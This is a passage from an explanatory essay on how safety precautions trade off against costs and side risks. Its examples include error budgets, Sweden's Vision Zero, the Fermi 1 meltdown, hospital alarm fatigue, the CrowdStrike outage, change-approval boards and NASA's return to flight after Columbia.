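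A staged release is much worse at catching rare faults. If the new version harms only 1 user in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 10,000 users will be harmed. It also helps little if the harm takes months to appear. But it works well against faults like the one in an update that CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent to Windows computers around the world in July 2024. CrowdStrike had not staged the release, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to stage such updates, though this means that the last customers to receive them wait longer for protection against new attacks.

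### Spending 43 minutes a month

Google's engineers developed a way to decide how much failure an online service should allow. The team that runs the service sets a target, for example that it should work 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% is the *error budget*. In a 30-day month it comes to

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

An availability target of 99.99% would allow 4.3 minutes of downtime a month, and 99.999% would allow 26 seconds. Each extra nine tends to cost more than the last, and users notice it less because their own phones and internet connections fail more often than the service does.

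Developers can keep releasing new features while some of the 43 minutes of allowed downtime remains, even though new features cause many of the outages. Once outages have used up the 43 minutes, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. Google's published example of such a policy exempts only the most urgent fixes and security patches. Because everyone agreed on the limit in advance, nobody has to argue after each outage about whether the developers were reckless.

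A service can also be too reliable. Google found that its teams depended on an internal system called Chubby as if it never failed, so its rare outages caused widespread trouble. Google's engineers began to shut Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it had comfortably beaten its reliability target.

Unlike an error budget, ALARP doesn't allow a mine where the risk of death is 1 in 14,600 to let that risk rise to 1 in 1,000. HSE will accept looser controls if good evidence shows that a danger is smaller than people thought, but Gilmartin, in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, warns railway companies that it is "extremely hard to justify making safety worse" to save money. The difference is reasonable, because forty-three minutes without email is a small loss that a company can make up the next month, while an outage of the same length at an ambulance switchboard could kill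 someone.

### Sweden's refusal to tolerate road deaths

Some people object to the idea of a tolerable number of deaths. Sweden's parliament rejected it in 1997 when it adopted *Vision Zero*, the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. Under this policy, planners may not accept deaths in exchange for faster journeys. They have to assume that drivers will make mistakes and build roads on which those mistakes are not fatal.

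The best-known result of Vision Zero is the "2+1" road, which has three lanes and a steel-cable barrier between the two directions of traffic. The middle lane alternates between directions along the road so that drivers can overtake. A driver who falls asleep hits the cable instead of an oncoming lorry. Vision Zero resembles fail-safe design because it is meant to prevent deaths even when crashes happen.

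Swedish road deaths rose at first, from 541 in 1997 to 591 in 2000. The government had aimed to halve them to about 270 by 2007, but 471 people died that year. Deaths then fell to 266 in 2010, partly because the official count began to leave out suicides, and to 221 in 2019, 59% below the 1997 figure.

It is hard to say how much of this the policy achieved. Over the same years, road deaths fell by 51%, from 3,599 to 1,752, in Great Britain, where officials continued to put a money value on preventing them. Cars became safer in both countries, and the financial crisis reduced traffic shortly before 2010. Sweden's roads were already among the world's safest in 1997, so a fall of the same size was perhaps harder to achieve there. Still, a gap of eight percentage points is weak evidence that the change of philosophy worked.

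The evidence for the cable barriers is better. Sweden's road research institute found that deaths fell by roughly three-quarters on the roads that got them. But barriers that save so many lives might well pass a cost-benefit test too. Supporters reply that the goal of zero made engineers look for such solutions, when they might otherwise have kept blaming drivers. That is plausible but hard to test. The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik raised a more basic objection in 1999. He argued that a country that spent enough on eliminating road deaths could end up with more deaths overall, because the money would no longer be available for other things that keep people alive.

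The two approaches differ less in practice than in principle. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* reports that Britain's road safety strategy of January 2026 also calls for a road system designed around human error. The strategy aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035.

### Doubtful numbers and the price of a life

Critics also object that ALARP depends on probabilities nobody can check, since no chemical plant has run for 100,000 years. HSE agrees that accident records can mislead if analysts choose too small a sample or too short a period, and that people who rely on the numbers alone may accept too little safety. Its main reply is that employers must follow good practice whatever their risk estimates show. When employers do calculate risks, they should test how much the result depends on the doubtful figures. The gross disproportion factor adds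 a further margin of safety.

A factor of 10 is too small a margin to make up for the worst errors in risk estimates. NASA's managers and engineers disagreed a thousandfold about the chance of losing a shuttle, so an ALARP calculation using the managers' lower figure could have led NASA to reject a precaution that was well worth taking. When estimates differ this much, finding out why is more useful than choosing a value for *F*.

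Putting a price on lives also offends people. Engineers answer that the £2,264,000 is a value for small reductions in risk across many people, and that nobody uses it to decide whether to rescue a particular trapped miner. HSE's framework allows rescuers to take risks that would otherwise be intolerable. An owner who turns down the blast enclosure has decided that preventing a death is worth less than £1 billion, even if they refuse to name a figure. According to the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, using explicit values more widely would increase spending on safety in some areas and curb it in others.

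This is a good defence of having a number, but it doesn't settle what the number should be. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value preventing a child's death twice as highly as preventing an adult's. It withdrew the policy in February 2026, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach.

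The decision also raises a question of fairness, since the company pays for the precaution while its workers and neighbours run most of the risk. Sandman (2006), a consultant on risk communication, advises companies to admit this and to stop claiming that they take "every possible precaution", which is never true. Instead, he says, they should tell people which precautions they almost took, explain why they decided against them, and invite disagreement. A company that did this would have its reasons on record before anything went wrong, though Sandman expects that to help "only a little" after a serious accident.

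## How can a precaution cause accidents of its own?

The calculation for the hypothetical chemical plant assumed that the automatic shutdown system would prevent nine explosions in ten and have no other effect. Real shutdown systems sometimes trip when nothing is wrong, and stopping a plant suddenly strains it. Suppose the system trips by mistake once a year. If one sudden stop in a million causes an explosion, the system adds a yearly risk of 1 in a million and removes 9 in a million, so the plant is still much safer with it. But if one stop in 50,000 causes an explosion, the system adds 20 in a million, and the plant would be safer without it.

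A *risk-risk trade-off* occurs when reducing one risk raises another. Let *R* be the expected loss that a precaution removes and *H* the expected loss that it adds. The precaution reduces expected loss by *R* − *H* overall, so it is worth having if that exceeds its cost. If *H* is larger than *R*, the precaution does more harm than good and is not worth having even if it is free.

### The metal plates that melted a reactor

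Fermi 1, near Detroit, was a nuclear reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Late in its design, someone worried that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added a metal cone to spread the fuel out and covered the cone with six plates of zirconium, which has a high melting point (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). The plates were about a millimetre thick, and three screws held each one in place (Costello, 1968, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*). According to a *Book Review* of the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a safety committee had insisted on the plates, which did not appear on the blueprints.

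The flowing sodium tore two zirconium plates loose and carried them up towards the core. On October 5, 1966, with the reactor at about 15% of full power, radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut it down. Lochbaum (2013) reports in *Meltdown Proof* that the zirconium had blocked about 97% of the coolant to two fuel assemblies. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other had melted. According to *Fermi*, a page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no abnormal amount of radiation escaped, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months.

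Engineers later decided that the total loss of coolant flow they had feared was impossible, and they removed the cone. If they were right, *R* was close to zero, and almost any side effect would have outweighed it. The designers did not know this. Lochbaum argues that they could have prevented the meltdown by asking what would happen if a plate came loose. His argument relies on hindsight, but the question also works as a general policy, because reviewers can ask it about every late addition to a design with little effort.

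His criticism of the operators is less convincing. In June and August they had noticed that the sodium leaving some assemblies was unusually hot, by up to 47% in August. They suspected faulty thermometers and moved four assemblies to check. This was a reasonable test, though it required running the reactor again.

Other safety measures in nuclear plants have had side effects. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky describe the restraints that stop pipes from whipping about if they burst and the dampers, called snubbers, that protect them in an earthquake. Both make the piping more rigid and so less able to cope with the heating and cooling of every start-up and shutdown, which happen far more often than earthquakes. An inspector told them, "Four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers." They also point out that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a safety test, for which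 the operators had switched off several protective systems.

Regulators sometimes reject a precaution for this reason. A Florida company proposed briefly running the emergency generators at its St. Lucie plant whenever the power grid was under strain, to check that they worked. The NRC's staff objected that running the generators without a load could damage them, and decided that the side effects outweighed the benefit. But Nichols and Wildavsky give few failure rates, so we can't tell from their cases how often a precaution does more harm than good.

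### Why a fourth guard can make theft more likely

Engineers often add backups to guard against failure. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who considered extra components both the main defence against reactor failures and the main source of them. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After September 11, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

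Suppose thieves attack a store of nuclear material in one year out of 100. Each guard has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the thieves, who succeed only if every guard misses them. Each guard also has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of stealing the material.

| Guards | Yearly chance that outsiders steal it | Yearly chance that a guard steals it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 in a million | 20 in a million | 1,020 in a million |
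| 2 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 80 | 81 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |

The second and third guards add some risk but remove much more. The fourth makes theft slightly more likely, although four guards are still far better than one. Someone who asks only whether guards do more good than harm will therefore not notice when the site should stop hiring them.

A corrupt guard who can defeat all the others is an example of what Sagan called a common-mode error. He also described "social shirking", in which guards relax because they rely on each other. If two relaxed guards each miss one attack in three, together they miss one in nine, which is slightly worse than a single alert guard. Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel better protected. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation to test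 all three and found support for two, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that common-mode error is a coherent mechanism, but it can't measure how many guards at a real site are corrupt.

### A false alarm every seven minutes

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood pressure looks wrong. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that staff in one children's intensive care unit recorded every alarm for a week and counted 2,176. About 68% were false, or roughly one every seven minutes, and staff had set off another 26% themselves while handling patients or equipment. Only 119, or about 5%, led to a change in treatment, which is about one every hour and a half.

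A larger study, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), found an even higher share of false alarms. The team stored all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care. Nurses checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeats and judged about 89% of them false.

People who hear this many false alarms may start to ignore them, a problem hospitals call *alarm fatigue*. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff in which 78% said that nuisance alarms reduced trust and led clinicians to switch alarms off when they shouldn't. The US Food and Drug Administration linked 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. Some of those alarms may have gone unanswered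 for other reasons, such as a shortage of nurses.

Suppose a monitor detects 90 of every 100 emergencies, and nurses respond in time to 95% of its real alarms, so they reach about 86 patients in time. A more sensitive setting detects 98 emergencies but produces so many false alarms that nurses respond in time to only 85% of the real ones, so they reach about 83 patients. The new setting would be an improvement only if nurses still responded in time to more than about 87% of real alarms.

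The hospital figures suggest that a hospital could remove many of its alarms without losing much protection, and possibly gain some. The figures don't show what real response rates are, and they are no reason to stop using monitors, which presumably save many more patients than they harm.

### Families who drive instead

A precaution can also make a safe activity so expensive or unpleasant that people switch to a more dangerous one. In the United States, children under two may fly on a parent's lap. In a 2003 paper in *Archives of Pediatrics & Adolescent Medicine*, Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated that if the government required a safety seat for each of these children, the seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes.

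But parents would usually have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is much more dangerous than flying the same distance. If more than about 5% to 10% of the families switched to driving, the extra road deaths would exceed the deaths prevented. Whether the rule would save lives therefore depends on the price of the seat. If airlines provided it free, families would have little reason to switch and *H* would be close to zero, but the airlines would still bear the cost. Even if nobody switched, the estimates imply that at $200 per round trip the rule would cost about $1.3 billion for each death prevented. The Federal Aviation Administration decided against the rule in 2005.

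People made a similar switch after September 11, this time out of fear. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2004 that many Americans had driven to avoid flying, and estimated that 353 more people died on the roads in the last three months of 2001 as a result. The attacks had killed 246 passengers and crew on the four planes. Gigerenzer later estimated about 1,500 extra road deaths over twelve months.

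These estimates compare actual road deaths with the number expected from earlier years, so they could include deaths with other causes. In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues found that the increase in fatal crashes was concentrated in the Northeast, where more of the drivers involved had also received citations for alcohol or drugs. They suggested stress as the explanation. Some people almost certainly died because they drove instead of flying, but the number is uncertain.

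Better evidence about an official precaution comes from the screening of checked baggage, which airports introduced at different times in 2002. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used those differences in timing to estimate that screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6%. In an early version of their paper, they attributed about 129 road deaths in the last three months of 2002 to travellers who drove to avoid the inconvenience. If deaths had continued at that rate, screening would have had to stop the bombing of two or three airliners a year, each carrying 200 people, to prevent more deaths than it caused. Nobody knows how many bombings it prevented, and its effect on driving may well have faded as travellers got used to the queues.

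The same kind of comparison arises when a country closes nuclear reactors and burns more coal.

### Security fixes that shut down computers

The CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 was a precaution. It contained new instructions for recognising a method that attackers had begun to use. The company's software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and a fault there can stop the whole machine. The instructions referred to 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one.

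CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing at every startup, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. One day's protection against one method of attack can hardly have been worth that much, so this update almost certainly did more harm than good. It is unclear whether CrowdStrike's software as a whole has done so, because nobody knows what the attacks it stopped over the years would have cost.

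In November 2026 a network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went down. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports two explanations. The agency said the outage happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He said some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. Both accounts could be true if the maintenance consisted of installing patches.

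Several large companies also had outages that month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks, too, blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found, though JPMorgan Chase publicly described its own problem as a software bug. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, so we can't assume that patching caused them all.

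Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). But waiting is also dangerous, because anyone who has not installed a security patch may be easier to attack once it is public. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that hackers are using AI to study patches, work out which flaws they repair, and exploit those flaws.

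Suppose an organisation can spend two days testing a security patch before installing it. Testing would reduce the chance of a £1 million outage from 5% to 1%, which cuts the expected loss by £40,000. But a successful attack would cost £10 million, and the organisation is exposed until it installs the patch. If the chance of a successful attack is 1 in 1,000 per day, the delay adds £20,000 of expected loss, and the organisation should test. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance is 1 in 100, the delay adds about £200,000, and the organisation should install the patch at once. That would still be the right decision if the patch then caused an outage, even though people would blame the rush.

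### Counting the side effects

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a general method for such comparisons. The analyst names the "target risk" that a precaution is meant to reduce and looks for "countervailing risks" that it might create. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether they involve the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they affect the same people.

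| Their name | New harm | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same people | A plate meant to limit a meltdown causes one |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | A heater that keeps pipes from freezing starts a fire |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Other people | A flood wall sends water into the next village |
| Risk transformation | Different kind | Other people | A slower bus spares pedestrians but brings doctors late to their patients |

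The analyst then compares the risks by how likely and severe the harms are, how many people they affect, when they would occur, and how good the evidence is. Who bears the new risk also matters, since a flood wall might reduce total damage but still be unfair to the next village if it sends water there.

Graham and Wiener also recommend looking for an option that lowers both risks. For example, a damaged reactor can give off hydrogen, which can catch fire. Nichols and Wildavsky explain that filling the reactor building with nitrogen prevents a fire, but workers then need breathing equipment to go inside, which makes inspections dangerous and less frequent. For its Sequoyah plant, the Tennessee Valley Authority chose electric igniters, which burn off the hydrogen in small amounts before it can build up.

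In *Harmful Precautions*, Perry uses the bus in the table to illustrate the objection that the Hand formula leaves out the harm a precaution does to other people. A driver taking medical staff to a hospital could slow down from fifty miles an hour to thirty. This would cost the driver $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500, so under the Hand formula the driver is negligent not to slow down. But the staff would then arrive late, which would cost patients $480. Because slowing down would cost $530 in total and prevent only $500 of harm, Perry concludes that the driver should not do it and that courts should count such harms.

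Slowing down still prevents $20 more harm than the delay causes, but that is less than the $50 it costs the driver. If the delay cost patients $600, slowing down would increase total harm.

In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz replied to this whole way of thinking. They argued that its users look hard for the side harms of a precaution and neglect its side benefits, so the method is biased against regulation. With side benefits *A* included, a precaution is worth taking when

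*R* + *A* > *C* + *H*

For example, a slower bus is also safer for its own passengers and uses less fuel. If those benefits are worth more than $30 a trip, the driver should slow down after all. Similarly, a safety seat protects a small child from injury in turbulence, a benefit that a count of crash deaths doesn't include.

A rule's side benefits can be much larger than its intended benefit. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited mercury emissions from power stations, at an estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. The mercury benefits it could value in money were only $4 million to $6 million a year. But the equipment that removes mercury also reduces fine particles, which damage people's hearts and lungs. Including the benefits of reducing these particles, the EPA estimated the total at $37 billion to $90 billion a year.

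## How can an organisation grow more cautious and keep making errors?

An organisation can drop a precaution once someone has shown that it does more harm than good, but it is unlikely to do so just after an accident, when removing any safeguard looks reckless. Some writers on safety think this can trap organisations in a cycle. After an error, managers add checks. The checks take time, so people make fewer and larger changes. When a large change goes wrong, the cause of the failure is harder to find, so people learn less and are more likely to make another error. Managers then add more checks.

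Suppose an online shop's programmers make 20 small changes to its software each month and release each one as soon as it is ready. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault that takes the site down, they cause an average of 0.4 outages a month. Each outage lasts about an hour, because the latest change is nearly always the cause, so the site is down for about 24 minutes a month on average.

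After an embarrassing outage, the manager sets up a board that has to approve every change. The board meets once a month, so the month's 20 changes now go out together. Suppose it catches half the faults. When the site goes down, the programmers have 20 changes to check instead of one, and if the trouble comes from two changes that clash, there are 190 possible pairs. If finding and fixing a fault now takes five hours instead of one, average downtime rises from 24 minutes a month to an hour, even with half as many faults. The board would have to catch 80% of the faults just to keep downtime where it was. But the manager sees only that outages have become longer and harder to explain, and adds a second board.

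The harm here comes from the delay rather than the checking. If a colleague checked each change on the day a programmer wrote it, and also caught half the faults, downtime would fall to 12 minutes a month. The board could still be worth having in a business where a fault destroyed customers' records instead of closing the shop for a few hours, because halving the number of faults might easily justify the wait.

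### Learning from small errors

The idea that caution can stop people from learning comes mainly from Aaron Wildavsky. His 1988 book *Searching for Safety* distinguished *anticipation*, which means preventing dangers, from *resilience*, which means recovering from them and learning afterwards. He agreed that a society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy. He objected to what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody try anything new until they can show it will do no harm. People mostly find out what is harmful by trying things, so this demand keeps them from getting the knowledge they would need to meet it.

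Before the online shop had the board, its programmers caused about five outages a year, and the lesson from each was obvious. Now they cause about two a year, but they may never be sure what went wrong.

Martin Katzman reviewed the book favourably for the Cato Institute but noted that risk managers already made the same distinction under other names. Insurers, for example, separate preventing a loss from limiting it afterwards, and good risk management does both. Katzman thought prevention worked well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic. With an unfamiliar technology, people don't know what to prevent, so a general ability to recover may be a better use of resources.

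Wildavsky also argued that taking risks makes societies richer, and that richer societies are safer. Katzman agreed that this holds on average over the long run, but not that every increase in wealth makes a society safer. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer.

People can learn from small errors only if someone reports them. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) reviewed research on why safety records stop improving and argued that safety bureaucracies can discourage people from reporting bad news, because managers reward low incident counts. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, in which the reported incident rate and the death rate moved in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.82). They read this as a sign that places with few reported incidents are more dangerous. But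 if Finnish workplaces became both safer and better at reporting over those 15 years, the same correlation would appear even if reporting had no effect on safety.

Dekker and Pitzer also cite a 2008 warning from BP that it had "too many risk processes", which had become too cumbersome to manage effectively. Two years later, a blowout at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. Many large companies that never had a blowout have probably written similar warnings, but BP's stands out because a disaster followed. Dekker and Pitzer chose which research to discuss with their idea in mind, so their review can show that the problem is plausible but not how common it is.

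### Why people tighten up under threat

The *threat-rigidity* hypothesis, which the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981, is one theory of why an organisation might respond to an error by adding checks instead of simplifying its work. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper, people under threat pay attention to fewer sources of information, and decisions move up the hierarchy. Both changes push an organisation towards the response it has practised most, which is likely to be another procedure if it is used to writing them.

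The theory fits the spiral less well than it first appears to. Staw and his colleagues expected a group to become more united when it blamed a threat on outside causes and thought it could overcome the threat. They expected more dissent and looser control when a group blamed its own failings. A team whose own mistake has just caused an outage is closer to the second case. Staw and his colleagues also thought rigidity could be the right response when conditions have changed only a little, since a method that worked before will often work again.

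Their paper reviewed earlier research and reported no new data. Much of its evidence about individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. Later studies give the theory some support. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* describes three studies of group decision-making in which members who felt threatened by a disagreement held on to their first opinions more rigidly than members who felt challenged by it. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* found that threats affected organisations' actions as earlier research had predicted. But in *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of four decades of work, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) concluded that researchers still need to establish which threats make people rigid, and under what conditions.

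Blame is a simpler explanation. In *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, Amalberti (2013) argued that the safer an industry becomes, the more readily the public and the courts look for someone to hold responsible after an accident. Managers then add procedures partly to protect themselves. They rarely get into trouble for adding a useless check, but if they remove a check, they may have to defend that decision after the next accident. This explains why checks accumulate even if nobody is thinking rigidly, though Amalberti offers it as an expert's observation, not a measured effect.

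### How a backlog can run away

Extra work can also cause errors directly. On March 27, 1977, a bomb closed the airport at Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, and two Boeing 747s diverted to Tenerife. The KLM crew had to leave soon or exceed their legal working hours. The runway was narrow for a 747, the control tower's messages were garbled, and a cloud was drifting towards them. A trained crew could have handled any one of these problems alone. The captain began to take off without clearance and hit the other 747, killing 583 people.

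Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built a mathematical model of how ordinary problems can pile up in this way. Problems arrive at some rate and join a backlog, where they stay until somebody solves them correctly. The size of the backlog determines how much stress people are under:

stress = (backlog ÷ time in which people want to clear it) ÷ normal rate of work

If people normally solve 10 problems a minute and want to clear a backlog of 20 within a minute, stress is 2. Stress then affects how fast they work:

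problems solved per minute = normal rate × effect of stress

A little stress makes people work faster. With too much stress, they lose track of what they are doing and make mistakes, so they solve fewer problems. Psychologists call this hump-shaped pattern the Yerkes-Dodson law.

The table applies the idea to an invented maintenance team, with days instead of minutes.

| Problems waiting | Solved per day | Daily change in backlog if 8 arrive | Daily change if 10 arrive |
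|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | +2 |
| 20 | 11 | −3 | −1 |
| 30 | 12 | −4 | −2 |
| 40 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 50 | 8 | 0 | +2 |
| 60 | 5 | +3 | +5 |

When eight problems arrive each day, the team normally has about 10 waiting. The *tipping point* is a backlog of 50. If a bad day leaves the team with 45, it solves about nine a day, so the backlog shrinks and soon returns to normal. If a slightly worse day leaves it with 55, it solves only six or seven a day, so the backlog grows, the team slows further, and it never recovers.

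If 10 problems arrive each day instead of eight, the team still copes, but it now has about 17 waiting on a normal day, and the tipping point has dropped to 40. A bad day that brings 35 extra problems used to be harmless, but it would now take the backlog to 52, and the team would not recover. At 12 arrivals a day the team has no margin left, because 12 is the most it can solve in a day.

Rudolph and Repenning's simulations behaved the same way. When they doubled the arrival rate for one minute, people worked faster and the backlog soon returned to normal, but when they raised it by 120% for one minute, the system collapsed. Uneven arrivals could also cause a collapse, even at the same average rate. In one pair of runs, the system coped with modest variation but collapsed after about an hour with twice as much.

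In 1,000 runs of the model at each of 12 levels of variation, the average time to collapse fell steeply as variation grew. Even at the lowest level, one run collapsed after 78 minutes, while the longest lasted 15,000 minutes.

Before the tipping point, working a little harder always solves the problem, so people learn that they can handle more and get no practice at recognising when they can't. Rudolph and Repenning suggest watching for a backlog that keeps growing while output first rises and then falls.

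They did not model safety checks. They define an interruption as an unexpected event from outside, which excludes planned checks. But checks take the same people's attention, so adding them could plausibly shrink the team's margin as two extra problems a day do. In that case, a check could seem harmless for months and then contribute to a collapse on one bad day.

This extension has a serious weakness, because the spiral is supposed to develop over months or years, and studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find the hump in the Yerkes-Dodson law. Rudolph and Repenning note this, and admit that psychologists dispute the law, which began with experiments that gave electric shocks to mice. They defend it for emergencies that last minutes or hours. The model is therefore a better guide to an emergency in a control room than to a company that has kept adding approval steps since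 a scandal.

Some rules reduce the load on people by removing a decision, although rules that require another form or signature add to it. Climbers on Everest often agree on a time at which everyone must turn back, even if they haven't reached the summit. High on the mountain they lack the oxygen to think clearly, so it helps to have made the decision already. Rudolph and Repenning argue that following such rules without question may be the best protection when problems are piling up, and that people should question the rules at base camp.

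### Approval boards in software companies

Software companies provide the most direct evidence on how approval affects the pace and size of changes. DORA, a research programme that Google now owns, asks people who work in software how quickly their teams deliver changes, how often they release them, what share of changes fail, and how long the teams take to recover from failures. According to DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* (2018), its studies had by then covered five years and more than 30,000 responses.

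DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in its 2019 research, teams that needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager delivered software more slowly. The research found no evidence that a more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Teams with more approvals also tended to release less often and in larger batches. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, had already found no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate, and called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

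That conclusion is stronger than a correlation can support. Suppose a bank's old system would fail on 30% of changes without a board and fails on 20% with one. A young company with a simpler system and no board also has a 20% failure rate. A survey comparing the two would find no difference, even though the board had prevented a third of the bank's failures. This worry is realistic because DORA says that organisations often add approvals when their systems have been unstable. The answers in DORA's survey also depend on people's own estimates of how their teams perform.

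Fowler notes in *State Of DevOps Report* that the best teams in DORA's surveys release many times a day and have a failure rate below 15%, while the weakest take months to release a change and have a failure rate of 46% to 60%. Part of that gap could arise because slower teams put more changes in each release. If each change has a 2% chance of a fault, a release with one change fails 2% of the time and a release with 40 changes fails 55% of the time. A team can therefore have a higher failure rate even if its programmers are equally careful and make no more faults per change. Larger releases still make each fault harder to trace.

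DORA describes nearly the whole spiral, warning that adding approvals after a failure leads to longer delays and larger batches, "creating a vicious cycle". But this is an interpretation of differences between teams. To show that the cycle happens, we would need records of the same teams before and after they added approvals.

DORA recommends that colleagues review each change while the work is under way, that automated tests catch faults early, and that risky changes get extra scrutiny. Treating every change alike spreads reviewers' attention too thinly, much as NASA did by giving thousands of shuttle parts the same label. DORA also found that teams performed better when everyone understood the existing approval process, so a company may benefit from making its process clearer even if its regulator won't let it remove a step. DORA found high performers in heavily regulated industries too.

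### NASA after Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and NASA had grown to accept it, as it had once accepted damaged O-rings. The accident investigators made 15 recommendations for NASA to carry out before shuttles flew again, and a group of outside experts checked its progress.

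Seven of those experts added their own observations to the group's report, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They wrote that NASA had spent at least $1.5 billion over two and a half years. They thought many of the improvements to the shuttle were real and often significant, but complained that NASA had worked in such a disorganised way that nobody could say how much safer the shuttle had become.

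Some of what Crippen and colleagues describe fits the argument against trying to fix everything. NASA promised to carry out all 15 of the investigators' recommendations before comparing them with the other dangers it was already tracking. The investigators acknowledged that they had not made that comparison either. Crippen and colleagues thought that, with better control of costs, NASA might have had money left to deal with hazards unrelated to foam.

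Paperwork also replaced judgement. NASA reviewed thousands of hazard reports at considerable cost, but the experts never received an overall assessment of the risk. Critics had repeatedly told the shuttle programme that it had too many waivers from its own rules. The engineers responsible for the fuel tank therefore listed its unproven features in a "Verification Limitations Document" to avoid needing waivers, and this made the exceptions harder to see.

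But most of the criticism is about haste and carelessness. NASA built or modified hardware before deciding what the hardware had to do. A senior manager told a review meeting that some items would not be certified and did not have to be, and nobody at the table objected. NASA also kept setting launch dates it could not meet. After the accident, it changed the date of the next flight 14 times, and the scheduled launch was never more than about a year away.

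These dates affected the engineering. Engineers worried that ice would form on part of the tank's oxygen line and break off. Because a launch was supposedly close, they fitted a simple "drip lip" instead of a heater. Doubts about the lip persisted, and NASA eventually rolled the shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater. Staff told the experts several times that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for two years.

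NASA therefore went through a long delay without getting most of its benefits. A planned two-year pause would probably have produced a better shuttle than a series of short postponements that added up to two and a half years. This does not show that caution caused errors. Crippen and colleagues mostly wanted more discipline: written requirements, proper engineering reports and real consequences for managers who skipped steps.

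They finished writing before the next launch, so they were not reacting to it. When Discovery took off on July 26, 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound came off the tank. It missed the shuttle, and the crew returned safely, but NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year. One flight is weak evidence about the whole effort. Cameras added since Columbia showed the foam coming off, so NASA had at least become better at detecting foam loss, though it had not prevented it.

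### Why airlines haven't spiralled

Airlines have many rules and very few accidents, which suggests that adding rules does not generally lead to more errors. In a 2001 paper on almost totally safe transport systems such as airlines, René Amalberti, a French doctor and safety researcher, argued that once accidents become very rare, more reporting and more rules stop reducing them, though they may still be necessary to keep accidents rare.

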